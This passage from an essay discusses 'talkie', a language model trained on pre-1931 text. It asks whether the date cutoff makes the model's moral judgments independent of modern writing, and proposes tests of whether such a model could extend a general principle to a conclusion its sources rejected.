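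A date cutoff therefore makes the shared source older but doesn't remove it. How much the cutoff helps depends on the age of the norm. People had condemned promise-breakers for thousands of years before 1930, so on that question talkie may be hardly more independent of the woman than a modern chatbot is. The cutoff removes a much larger share of the writing in favour of same-sex relationships or married women's careers.

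These newer views allow a more interesting test. Levine and colleagues mention Demis Hassabis's question of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The equivalent test for moral views would be whether a vintage model could reach a view that almost nobody in its training text held but many people later adopted. This test doesn't work on a modern chatbot, because its training text includes the later writing.

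The result would be hard to interpret. Most modern moral views had some defenders before 1931, so the model might be repeating a minority. Researchers would have to estimate how much of the corpus supported each side, and ideally retrain the model without the minority's writing. That would require filtering the corpus by subject, which the date cutoff was supposed to avoid. The test could show that the model had gone beyond its sources, but not that its view was correct, because a view can become popular later without being correct.

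In the conversations that Yakura and colleagues collected, participants often pointed out that talkie endorsed equality in general but not in its judgments about particular groups. People have used inconsistencies like this to criticise the morals they grew up with, and the test might use them too. Researchers could give the base model a general principle endorsed in its sources, along with relevant facts about a group, and measure whether its judgment of that group changes more than it does after an unrelated passage of the same length.

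At its present size, talkie may not be capable of much of this reasoning. Given a few examples of computer programs, which didn't exist in 1930, it wrote a program to decode a simple cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, and its other successes were about as simple. If a larger vintage model did extend a principle to people whom nearly all its sources had excluded, it would still have learned the principle from those sources, but it would have used it to reach a conclusion that they had rejected.
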